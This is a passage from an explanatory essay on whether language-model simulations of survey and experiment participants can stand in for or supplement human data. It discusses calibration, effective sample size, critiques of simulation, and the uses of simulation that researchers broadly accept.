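Calibration depends on the correlation across people in the same condition. The 0.85 from the *Nature* study's working paper is a correlation across experimental effects, so it should not be used in this formula. In the example with three messages, the model ranked the effects perfectly but gave everyone in a condition the same rating. Its ratings would add nothing to a calibrated estimate, because they contain no information about how the people surveyed differ from those who weren't.

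Conversely, a model whose ratings are all too high and too close together can still be useful for calibration, as long as it gives higher ratings to the people who really are more supportive. The subtraction removes the bias in the average, and λ corrects for the spread. Unfortunately, digital twins are worst at telling individuals apart.

Better models can raise the correlation between simulated and human answers only up to a limit, because people's answers are noisy. When Abdel Haq and colleagues asked people twice to choose between life stories, the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.489. If answers vary randomly in the way the researchers assume, even a model that perfectly predicted each person's settled preference would reach a correlation of only about 0.70 with a single set of answers. On that task, adding such a model's simulated answers would make a sample of 400 people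 about as informative as one of 780.

Actual gains have been much smaller. Hullman reports that calibration has increased the effective sample size by at most about 15% in existing demonstrations, even with far more simulated answers than human ones. With unlimited simulated answers, weighted optimally, a 15% gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36 between simulated and human answers.

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues improved predictions for unseen studies by retraining models on past experiments. Retraining might also improve calibration if it helps models tell people apart. Even a small gain could be worthwhile when each participant costs hundreds of dollars or the people of interest are hard to recruit. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work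 out when several kinds of correction improve precision, and provide software to help researchers divide a budget between human participants and simulations.

### How far the evidence goes

Supporters of simulation think more research can fix its faults. Anthis, whose group collected 53 studies comparing models with people, argued in 2025 that social scientists need tools that can keep up with a fast-changing society. According to Miller, Anthis thought one more year of work could substantially improve simulations if other researchers joined in.

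That year has passed, and the results are mixed. Newer simulations based on interviews and survey answers resemble the people they represent more than they resemble a generic model. But *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, September 2026) describes a study in which digital twins still didn't replicate the views of the people they were modeled on. In Zhang and Ma's pandemic simulations, the date in the prompt made little difference, so keeping up with changes in society may be especially difficult.

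*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) makes the more basic objection that models can't simulate people in situations too far from their training data. Ashokkumar and colleagues' success with unpublished studies shows that GPT-4 wasn't just reciting results, but not that it could predict responses to something without precedent. An unpublished study can still concern a familiar subject, and GPT-4's training data probably included a great deal about how Americans respond to political messages, even if it didn't include a particular experiment.

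*LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, a 2026 position paper, accepts that GPT-4 predicted the effects well but argues that simulations cannot replace human participants. It argues that the model may have learned a simulated result from its training text, the roles assigned in the prompt may have produced it, or it may have emerged from the agents' interaction.

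For example, imagine a simulated town that splits into hostile camps after a rumour. The town may split because the model was trained on many stories in which rumours divide towns, or because the prompt described half the residents as partisans. The simulation would be evidence about how conversation divides people only if the residents' conversations caused the split. A researcher could test this by rerunning the simulation without the conversations. If the town still splits, the conversations weren't the cause.

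This argument is strongest when a researcher wants to explain why something happens. Someone who only wants to forecast which of two messages will work better may not need to know how the model reaches its answer, as long as it has been accurate on similar messages. Calibration doesn't require an explanation either, since it removes the model's bias whatever the cause. But it corrects only the quantity that researchers have also measured in people, so a calibrated estimate of how many residents are hostile would not show why they are hostile.

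### Uses each side accepts

Both sides accept simulation as preparation for a human study. For example, a simulated pilot can reveal confusing instructions or help a researcher choose between designs. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) supports a similar use for questionnaires. In four preregistered studies, simulated data reliably reproduced how questions clustered in human data but did not reliably measure individuals.

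Simulated answers are particularly useful for choosing which interventions to test, because the choice depends on the ranking of effects and a human experiment will catch most mistakes. Suppose a researcher has 20 messages and can test only one. If the real and simulated effects follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.5, the message that does best in simulation will on average beat a random message by half as much as the best message does. A simulated pilot is much less suitable for choosing a sample size, because exaggerated effects lead the researcher to recruit too few people.

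According to the position paper, researchers can also use simulations to generate hypotheses and forecasts. Hullman is more cautious about searching simulated data for new effects, because many real effects in behavioural science are small, and a slight bias could hide them or be mistaken for them. She suggests that researchers instead use models to challenge their own assumptions. A model could generate datasets in which an effect is weak or occurs only in some people, and the researcher could check whether the planned analysis would still work.

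Researchers disagree more about simulating studies that nobody can run on people. *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science* (2026) argues that well-tuned models can substitute for human subjects, including when researchers speculate about experiments they can't conduct. Others have proposed simulating people from the past, or using models to repeat experiments that would now be unethical. Simulation would save the most effort in these cases, but researchers have no human answers to check it against. Simulations might still suggest ideas worth looking for in historical records.

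Hullman and colleagues accept simulated answers for confirming a hypothesis only if researchers also collect human answers and apply a statistical correction. Van Loon and Kanopka similarly consider simulated participants unreliable as replacements for real ones but useful for making estimates from real participants more precise. Ashokkumar and colleagues also describe models as a way to augment experiments. A study with 400 people and 10,000 simulated answers could meet Hullman and colleagues' standard, but if the correlation between simulated and human answers were 0.2, its results would be about as precise as those from 416 people alone.
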